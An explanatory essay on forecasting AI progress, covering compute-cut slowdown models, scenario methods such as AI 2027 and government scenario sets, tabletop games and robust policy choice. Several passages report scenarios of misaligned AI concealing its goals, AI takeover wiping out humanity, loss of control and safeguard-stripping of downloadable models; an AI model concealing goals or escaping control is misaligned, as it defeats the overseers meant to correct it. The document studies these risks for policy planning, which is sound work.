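The interval of 3.5 to 8 covers most of the possible range, because the formula always gives a value between *k* and ten. This is true even though the interval may look fairly narrow for a forecast about superintelligence. Like the earlier Monte Carlo results, it also assumes the equations are correct.

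According to Larsen, most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. That rate affects the estimate of *β*, which can't be observed directly but can be inferred by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. *β* would be 0.5 if effort doubled and efficiency quadrupled every year, and 1 if both doubled. With *k* at 3.2, the slowdown is 4.7 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. So the slower software is improving today, the larger the slowdown from a cut in compute.

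The project's analysis puts current software progress at perhaps tenfold a year. Most published estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months; a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; and an academic estimate of about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI systems and tests on one scale, gives higher figures than earlier work but is broadly consistent with it. If the lower estimates are right and the other inputs stay the same, the slowdown should be somewhat more than sixfold. The estimates may not all count the same improvements, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on software progress,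 including whether automating AI research would accelerate progress.

### How much time would a cut buy?

How much time a sixfold slowdown adds depends on how much of the takeoff remains. If two years remain with frozen inputs, a tenfold cut in compute stretches them to twelve, adding ten years. If six months remain, the same cut stretches them to three years, adding two and a half. A government that waits for unmistakable signs of danger will therefore gain less time from the same cut.

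Timing matters for milder measures too. In one set of runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Model produced an Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. Capping compute for experiments and training at its level at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder to 2039. A cap imposed at the start of 2029 delayed the Automated Coder only to March 2031, but the takeoff that followed still lasted four years instead of 16 months.

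A rival model gives compute an even larger role. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is the only thing holding back better algorithms. More labour, human or artificial, would not help, so the assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady exponential rates since 2019, and from this the three derive a simple rule:

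*growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute*

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Applying this rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, moves the forecast arrival of AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

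Their evidence comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. Time horizons, mostly inferred from scores on other tests, rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation within them. But the gains levelled off among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

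The two models differ most over what happens when compute stops growing. Under the rule, growth in the time horizon eventually falls to zero. In the AI Futures Model, AI with better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so progress can continue and in some runs accelerate. The Llama and Qwen comparison can't settle this, because it concerns how compute turns into capability, not whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can't, a cut should achieve more than the sixfold estimate implies.

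### What the slowdown factor leaves out

The calculation assumes the cut is already in force, so the slowdown factor is the same however likely or unlikely governments are to impose one. A government that acted alone would slow its own companies while foreign ones carried on at the old pace. *AI 2040* relies on an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives one plausible reason China might accept, which is that it is currently losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

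Each side would also have to check that the other had complied. Large data centres are hard to hide and chip makers keep records of their customers, so the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring how the chips are used does not exist yet and, according to Astral Codex Ten, would take one or two years to get ready. A limit on research compute needs this monitoring more than a simple cap on chips does, because the same chips can run experiments one day and serve customers the next.

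Cheating reduces the slowdown quickly. Suppose an agreement lets a company keep a tenth of its research compute, and the company secretly keeps another twentieth, for a total of 15 percent. If each tenfold cut slows takeoff sixfold, the slowdown falls from sixfold to about 4.4-fold. A secret project with only the missing 1.5 percent of chips would be about 26 times slower than one with all of them, provided the formula still holds for so large a reduction. The forecasting project itself estimates that such a group would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

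Smugglers already evade chip controls. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates how much AI compute they have brought into China. A company could also escape the limit by discovering a learning method that needs far less compute. Software improves smoothly in the equations, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of such a breakthrough.

To turn one year into six, the cut must also hold for six years, through elections and changes of leadership. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades. If the companies only set their chips aside, they could use them for research again when the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* develops this objection.

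Extra time makes a disaster less likely only if people use it well. In *AI 2040*, the two governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts and have it work for years on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. A government could get the same sixfold slowdown and do nothing with the time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a pause that fails to reduce the danger can leave the world worse off, because it uses up political will and any lead over rivals. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but expects managing it well to help more than the slowdown itself.

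## How is a narrative scenario written?

The AI Futures Model can estimate how long a takeoff would last after a cut in compute, but it can't show whether a president would order the cut or how China would respond. Scenario writers try to work out what people would do. Some write forward from the present, one period at a time. Others combine the biggest uncertainties into contrasting futures, or ask people to play out the events in a game. Most well-known AI scenarios mix these methods.

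### Writing forward from the present

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on short histories of the future. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, and asked what would most plausibly happen in 2023. He repeated this for each year up to 2026.

Each year in a narrative scenario has to follow from the years before it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, researchers in 2025 build an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In 2026, companies use the same technique to make AI assistants that finally work. The resulting boom causes a chip shortage just when manufacturers thought they had caught up with demand.

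Most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo wanted to avoid this, because nobody arranges real events that way. He also found most serious discussion of AI too abstract. People argued about takeoff speeds or economic growth but rarely described a particular year. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write even one plausible version, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

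Kokotajlo also found it hard to write his scenario. He had to invent many details, and whenever he asked himself what would really happen, he noticed how little he knew. At several points he thought an event seemed implausible but kept it because he couldn't come up with anything better. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He had planned to continue past 2026, but his draft of 2027 led to an AI takeover, which he found difficult to write about. He never finished that draft, so the published story ends in 2026, before any takeover.

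Kokotajlo and his four co-authors used the same method for *AI 2027* but included far more numbers. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also wrote separate research papers on timelines, takeoff and the goals that AI systems might have, and more than 100 people gave them feedback.

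The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents help with its AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without the agents, and by January 2027 three times as fast. The authors attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to compute, so the 50 percent gain speeds up overall progress by only about 25 percent.

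Chinese intelligence officers plan to steal OpenBrain's best model. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. They could steal a mediocre model now or wait for a better one, but by then OpenBrain may be too secure to steal from.

Eventually OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to build a safer system, and people keep control.

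The authors say they wrote the race ending without aiming for any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so they knew in advance roughly where they wanted it to end. The race ending is therefore closer to what they expected, and the fact that there are two endings doesn't make them equally likely.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to AI 2027 explaining that the year in the title had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

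Another co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the events were still the group's best guess. He thinks this separates a scenario forecast from most fiction, which authors write to entertain or to prove a point. A review in Inference Magazine recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to the authors' beliefs. That seems fair, since even an honest forecast can persuade people because it is a good story.

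### Combining the big uncertainties

The UK's Government Office for Science began with what it calls *critical uncertainties*, factors that will strongly influence the future of AI and that nobody can predict well. For its first set of scenarios, it chose five and considered two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Its analysts then used a technique called *morphological analysis*. They compared every outcome with every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each.

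The six uncertainties in the June 2026 edition are how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in developing and using it, how secure it is, how far people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how well governments cooperate. The office used to treat displacement as part of adoption, but separated the two because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job losses.

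| 2026 scenario | The world in 2030 | Closest earlier scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, adoption is limited and security measures contain most harm | AI Disappoints | Adoption score lowered from 2 to 1; AI is easier to access |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread | AI "Wild West" | Capability score lowered from 3 to 1 |
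| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | None | New scenario |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work, firms replace many workers and much of the profit goes overseas | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption score raised from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems conceal their goals | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Safety score lowered from 4 to 1; includes themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which the office dropped |

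The scores run from 1 to 5, but they are relative to what the Government Office for Science considers plausible for 2030, and its expectations have risen. In its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the scenario AI Disappoints had a capability score of 1 and described AI that had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. Slow Burn, in the 2026 edition, also has a capability score of 1, but its AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The scores are also rough, as the 2026 edition gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself and a 2 in the comparison with the earlier set.

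The choice of scenarios also reflects their purpose. The office left largely benign futures out of the first set because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. It later added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks and opportunities. The number of scenarios that go badly is therefore not evidence of how likely disaster is.

The 2026 set of five scenarios still lacks one in which AI becomes very capable but adoption stays low. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it concedes that laws, costs or organisational habits could prevent this. A department planning for unemployment might want to write the missing scenario, since job losses could then be much smaller than AI's capabilities would suggest.

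CFG used a larger version of the same method. Its team listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

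A single assumption can remove many futures at once. CFG ruled out an escalating AI rivalry between the American and Chinese governments unless AI can already speed up AI research. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It is debatable, since governments could easily race towards a capability they wrongly believe is near. CFG made other cuts for relevance. It left out any future with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy decisions, "not because it is unlikely".

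The team then wrote each story year by year, much as Kokotajlo had, and revised the drafts with feedback from 20 outside experts. Each finished scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* splits into two endings.

| CFG scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI becomes cheap, useful and widely available | Hackers use downloadable models to cause chaos |
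| Big AI | AI agents power economic growth, at a cost to workers | A few companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | AI progresses steadily under international control | A pause gives way to renewed competition |
| Arms Race | China invades Taiwan | The powers settle into a long standoff |
| Take-off | People lose control of AI | Many developers around the world share the lead |

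In Plateau, the split comes from one experiment. A company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but people go on using the AI they already have. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. In December 2027, a group of researchers removes the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models, but uncensored versions are already circulating.

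The expert feedback changed some of the plots. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought governments might act more cautiously and remain rivals for years, so CFG wrote both endings.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used only two dimensions: safety and responsibility, and inclusion and access. These gave a two-by-two grid of four futures. The world achieves both goals in one future, neither in another, and one at the expense of the other in the remaining two. The OECD's expert group on AI spent a year identifying and ranking more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs, and its scenarios were a key input to a meeting on the future of AI governance (OECD, 2025). At the meeting, in October 2024, officials discussed the four futures with representatives of business and trade unions (OECD, 2024).

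Delegates can easily keep four futures in mind during a short meeting. But both axes describe what governments hope to achieve, so the grid gives little idea of what might help or hinder them. A later OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), instead describes four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down by 2030.

The scenario sets are less independent than they look. CFG's experts included Kokotajlo, his co-author Eli Lifland, and Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model. Hobbs and Docherty also contributed to CFG's work, and the Government Office for Science lists their paper among its references. Several sets feature automated AI research and a race between the United States and China partly because the same people influenced them.

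### Playing the events out

In a *tabletop exercise*, several people, rather than one author, make the decisions in a scenario. A facilitator describes the opening situation and assigns roles, such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the Chinese leadership. Somebody may also play the AI systems. In each round, which might represent a few months, the players negotiate and announce what they will do. The facilitator uses rules, dice or judgement to decide the results, then describes the new situation. After the last round, the group usually discusses why people acted as they did.

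Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running games about AI, with teams playing governments and companies that compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilize the situation. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly affected play.

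The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when writing *AI 2027*. Its account of its methods includes the number of games but not how often they ended in disaster, a treaty or something else. Even a full tally would be hard to interpret. If 20 of 25 games had ended in a race, that would not mean a real race was 80 percent likely, because the games probably shared many of their facilitators, rules and assumptions about the technology. For example, if the rules set AI research to be automated by 2027, that will happen in every game.

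Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence remains when results are related in this way:

*equivalent number of independent games = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of games played, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two games' outcomes, from 0 for unrelated games to 1 for games that always end alike. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these exercises. If it were 0.5, 25 games would give only as much information as about 1.9 independent games, and 250 games as much as 2.0. Repeating the same game therefore soon stops helping, and a different team with different rules would add more.

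Even fully independent games would only show how people behave in games. A player who orders a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre doesn't face the consequences, and will probably never see the intelligence a real president would have.

Games are better at revealing possibilities. If a player finds a loophole that a treaty's designers missed, the discovery is useful however unlikely the player's move was. It is also useful to learn from a former official that no president could legally give the order on which a plan depends. A single game can be enough to reveal such problems.

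### Checking a plot against the numbers

Writers can use a model to help find events in a story that are physically or economically impossible. CFG checked the largest training run in each of its scenarios this way. It started from an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest run of 2024. In Take-off, the fastest scenario, the largest run initially grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would need about 8.5 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI considers runs of up to 10²⁹ feasible by then, so the run would need more than eight times as much compute as the world could probably supply.

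CFG therefore assumed that growth would slow as developers ran short of power, chips and data. If each year's growth factor in Take-off is 0.9 times the previous one, the 2030 run needs about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations. That still exceeds Epoch's limit, although the limit applies only to models that developers train from scratch. In Arms Race, growth starts at 3.25-fold a year and slows a little faster, so the 2030 run needs about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, which is within the limit.

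*AI 2027* includes enough figures for readers to make similar checks. It says OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, a thousand times more than GPT-4. But it also estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the correct multiple is 500.

The electricity figures are more puzzling. In the scenario, AI uses a peak of 38 gigawatts worldwide in 2026, 33 of them in the United States. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, which would need 4.6 gigawatts if its chips were as efficient as everyone else's. Together the two countries would use 37.6 gigawatts, leaving almost nothing for Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Compute and power are different measures, so there may be an explanation, and the plot would still work if the figures were corrected. But readers can notice the problem only because the scenario gives specific figures instead of just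 describing America as far ahead.

A quantitative model can also keep a writer from overestimating AI progress. Suppose that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year, and that AI then makes research on algorithms 100 times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. If this continued for a year, the cost would halve 100 times, and training would cost practically nothing. But *AI 2027* points out that faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI researchers would run out after about 18 to 37 days.

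Modellers can also use stories to correct their models. Most models of AI progress assume that compute grows smoothly, but this assumption is hard to maintain once a writer has to describe events. In CFG's story of a war over Taiwan, the invasion disrupts the supply of chips, which slows the growth of training runs. In Diplomacy, a major AI accident has a similar effect. A modeller who reads these stories may add a chance of sudden interruptions, which would spread the forecast dates over a longer period.

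Such checks work only if the numbers come from outside the story. CFG took many of its yearly estimates from its own narratives, so its graphs mostly restate the plots, although the ceilings from Epoch and *AI 2027* are independent constraints. The Government Office for Science has done less checking. Its high-adoption scenarios assume that compute keeps growing exponentially and that AI becomes much cheaper than human workers. It recommends further modelling to find out whether technical limits would prevent the futures it describes.

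### The problem of many joined steps

A story can pass all these checks and still be very unlikely. Suppose that it has 20 steps, and that each has a 90 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

*0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12*

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has 20 steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has about a 12 percent chance of coming true. If each step is 80 percent likely, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Adding another uncertain step lowers it further.

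Each event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, but readers tend to feel the opposite. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In one experiment, they asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its question required an extra event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

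*AI 2027* includes many details, such as what OpenBrain's executives worry about, how the job market changes and how many people march against AI in Washington. Each detail makes the world easier to picture but also makes the complete story less probable.

Kokotajlo told Clara Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his 2021 story was his best guess at how events would continue from year to year, and that he was never confident everything in it would happen. When he published the story, *What 2026 looks like*, he challenged critics to produce an equally detailed one that turned out more accurate. This is a fair way to compare two storytellers, since any detailed future is improbable, including one in which AI changes very little. It is less helpful to a minister deciding how much to spend preparing for the future one story describes.

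His stronger reply is that writing a concrete story reveals problems that abstract argument hides, such as the timing of the Chinese theft in *AI 2027*. A person could discuss the US-China race for hours without asking when China would try to steal a model. A writer whose story has reached mid-2026 has to decide, and may then realise that securing the model early is worth more than securing it a year later. CFG's Plateau raises a similar problem for anyone who proposes to regulate downloadable models after the first serious incident, because by then the law can't remove the copies people already have.

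This reply successfully defends writing scenarios, because the theft can reveal a flaw in a security plan even if the theft is unlikely. But the reply gives no reason to believe the whole story, and the objection about joined steps still applies to anyone who treats *AI 2027* as a timetable.

The 12 percent figure can also mislead, because it is the probability of the whole story, not of the danger the story describes. Few conclusions depend on all 20 steps. If the protest in Washington never happened, for example, OpenBrain's security could still be just as bad. If a policy recommendation needs only three of the steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three happen is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. The danger might also arise in a way the author never considered, which would make it more likely still.

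Kokotajlo knew where he had settled for an implausible event because he couldn't think of a better one, but readers of a polished scenario can't easily spot those places. *AI 2027* usefully warns that it relies mostly on existing trends until the end of 2026 and becomes much more speculative afterwards. It says that events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than it describes. It would help if scenario writers also gave a rough probability for each step and marked the steps on which their advice depends.

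## How can policies be chosen when nobody knows which scenario will come true?

An official who reads the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, or the British government's five, has to act before anyone knows which is closest to the truth. Neither publisher says which scenario is most likely, so she can't simply plan for that one. Asking another expert may not help. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how risky it is.

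Choosing AI policy involves *deep uncertainty*, which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines as a situation where the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. A roulette player's uncertainty isn't deep, because she knows the odds even though she doesn't know where the ball will land.

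The usual approach is to predict what will happen and then choose the best response. Under deep uncertainty, people may argue about the prediction instead of the policy, or agree on a prediction and adopt a policy that fails when the prediction is wrong. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

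### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

In *robust decision making*, a method from RAND, planners start with a policy rather than a forecast. They take a policy, often the one they already have, and look for futures in which it fails. First, everyone involved agrees on the goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and look for what the failures have in common. The planners decide whether preventing those failures is worth the cost. If it is, they revise the policy and test it again.

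In 2007 RAND used this method to help a water wholesaler in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. The agency's 2005 plan relied on a 75 percent increase in groundwater use and a sevenfold increase in recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. It counted the plan as failing if its cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

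The analysts had varied six factors, and the plan failed only when changes in three of them happened together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10 percent, water soaking into the region's aquifers decreased by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. An analyst who changed one factor at a time would have missed the problem.

RAND then tested a version of the plan that kept the same first steps but added a check every five years. The agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency eventually chose a plan that also included more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, and that plan failed in 25. A plan with every improvement on the list would have prevented almost all the failures, but it would have been harder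 to carry out.

The analysts spread their 200 futures across a range of assumptions without judging how likely each one was, so a plan that fails in 120 of them does not have a 60 percent chance of failing.

The method can also show what someone would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others, and found that the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. Members of Congress therefore only had to agree on whether a future Congress would really pay nothing, not on how much it would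 pay. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though RAND isn't a neutral judge of its own influence.

The main models of AI progress don't forecast whether the outcome will be good, so planners who apply this approach to AI tend to use people's judgements about a few scenarios instead of computer runs.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest regret

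Suppose a government is considering three policies, and its advisers score each one from 0 to 10 in three possible futures. Policy P spreads today's AI through the economy as fast as possible. Policy Q combines testing and inspection with moderate public investment. Policy R puts strict emergency controls on the most advanced systems. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress |
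|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy Q | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Policy R | 0 | 3 | 9 |

*Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best policy in the same future. For example, if AI progress is slow and the best policy, P, scores 10 while policy Q scores 6, Q's regret in that future is 4.

| | Regret if slow | Regret if medium | Regret if fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
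| Policy Q | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy R | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

A government that wants to minimize its worst regret chooses Q. Q is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it never scores more than 4 points below the best policy for that future.

This rule uses no probabilities, so the choice would be the same if slow progress were almost certain. That can't be right for a government that has good evidence about the pace of AI. Call the probability of slow progress *s*, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely. The expected scores are:

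*P: 10s + (2 + 0) × (1 − s) / 2 = 1 + 9s*

*Q: 6s + (6 + 5) × (1 − s) / 2 = 5.5 + 0.5s*

*R: 0s + (3 + 9) × (1 − s) / 2 = 6 − 6s*

P has a higher expected score than Q when *s* is above 4.5 / 8.5, or about 53 percent. R has a higher expected score than Q when *s* is below about 8 percent. Between those limits, Q has the highest expected score as well as the smallest worst-case regret.

Two advisers who put the chance of slow progress at 15 percent and 50 percent can therefore agree on Q without resolving their disagreement. A third, who puts it at 70 percent, has good reason to prefer P. The government still needs a forecast, but a rough one is enough if it shows whether the chance of slow progress is above or below about 53 percent.

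Some planners use a simpler rule, *robust satisficing*, and look for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. If the minimum acceptable score is 5, only Q passes in all three, and if it is 6, no policy does. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss two challenges to this rule. One is that it may seem sensible only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities. Q's score of 5 under fast progress looks valuable to someone who thinks fast progress could well happen, but much less so to someone who gives it one chance in a million. The other is that planners need a reason to settle for a good enough policy when they could look for the best one and still take robustness into account.

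### Twenty policies in five scenarios

CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies the idea of robustness to European policy. The think tank began with more than forty proposals, mainly from the work behind its scenarios and from a report on Europe and AGI that its researchers wrote with RAND Europe and several universities. It then looked for those that would strengthen Europe's position in all five scenarios.

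Working independently, seven CFG staff members scored each proposal from 1 to 3 on urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation. They also noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable and any in which it could backfire, and recorded how confident they were in recommending it. Each then voted for ten favourites. CFG kept twenty proposals that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged proposals as potentially controversial, without ruling them out, if at least three of the seven saw a serious downside in particular scenarios.

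| Option | Most valuable in | Least valuable in | Political feasibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Take-off, Arms Race | Plateau | Medium | High |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks | Take-off, Arms Race | Plateau | High | Moderate |
| Fund research to make AI models harder to misuse | Plateau | Big AI | Medium | High |
| Unify EU capital markets | Big AI, Arms Race | Plateau | Low | High |
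| Protect tax revenue if AI replaces workers | Take-off | Plateau | Low | High |

The case for hiring AI experts is one of the strongest, because a government needs them whether it is regulating dominant companies, negotiating a treaty or responding to an emergency. CFG gives a Dutch example of what can happen without them. The government commissioned a study of AI that took three and a half years and came out three weeks before ChatGPT. The 500-page study did not mention large language models.

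CFG rates six options as very urgent, but its summary and conclusion give different lists. Both include capital markets, special zones for building data centres, cyber defence and basic research on AI safety. The summary also includes hiring experts and making models harder to misuse. The conclusion instead includes simpler digital regulation and a stronger European position in the semiconductor industry. A minister with money for only the six most urgent measures would not know which to fund.

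The judges also all worked for CFG, which had written the scenarios and helped write the main source of proposals. A proposal that fitted CFG's worldview therefore had an advantage at every stage. CFG acknowledges that its scores are subjective and calls them indicative.

The judges scored the options one at a time, although CFG insists that they work as a package. For example, a "CERN for AI", a large public laboratory shared by several countries, would need the computing power that the special zones are meant to supply. Its value therefore depends on whether governments create the zones. CFG concedes that its method doesn't capture such connections.

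An option can also do well on the test without improving safety. For example, giving Europe more computing power can help it a great deal in Take-off without making people any less likely to lose control of AI.

### Working backwards from a crisis

Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in an AI emergency. Military and disaster planners call this approach *capability-based planning*. They work out which abilities would be useful in many possible crises, so they don't need to predict which one will come. The list of abilities still depends on which crises they choose. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, so its list leaned heavily towards terrorism.

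To make this sort of bias easier to see, the team decided in advance how its scenarios should differ. It chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, it chose three either-or questions. The questions for cyberattacks are whether somebody intended the harm, whether a few actors or many have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team then looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations of answers. The paper gives the final number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

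The team also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. The raters ask whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do, each on a three-point scale.

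A government can use the same ratings to produce several rankings, depending on what it cares about most.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
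| Worst-case | It helps at least partly, has no substitute, and the crisis threatens humanity's existence |

The first rule has a slightly misleading name, because it doesn't compare a capability with the best alternative, as regret does.

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it treats the results as illustrative. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it was willing to accept. Some of the work would also be cheap, such as naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

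The decisive-only rule gave a very different ranking. Containing AI systems already in use met it in 32 percent of scenarios, more than any other capability, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4 percent. Good coordination is useful in almost every scenario, but on these ratings it rarely changes the course of a crisis by itself.

Governments would need to prepare most of these capabilities in advance. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Existing institutions can do part of the work of responding to biological threats and cyberattacks.

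In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and would fail if any of the 12 was missing. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only about 28 percent. A government with 11 of them might be no better prepared than a government with none, in which case adding the twelfth would help more than adding all the others had. A ranking of individual capabilities can't show how much the value of each depends on having the rest.

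### Acting when a signal appears

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

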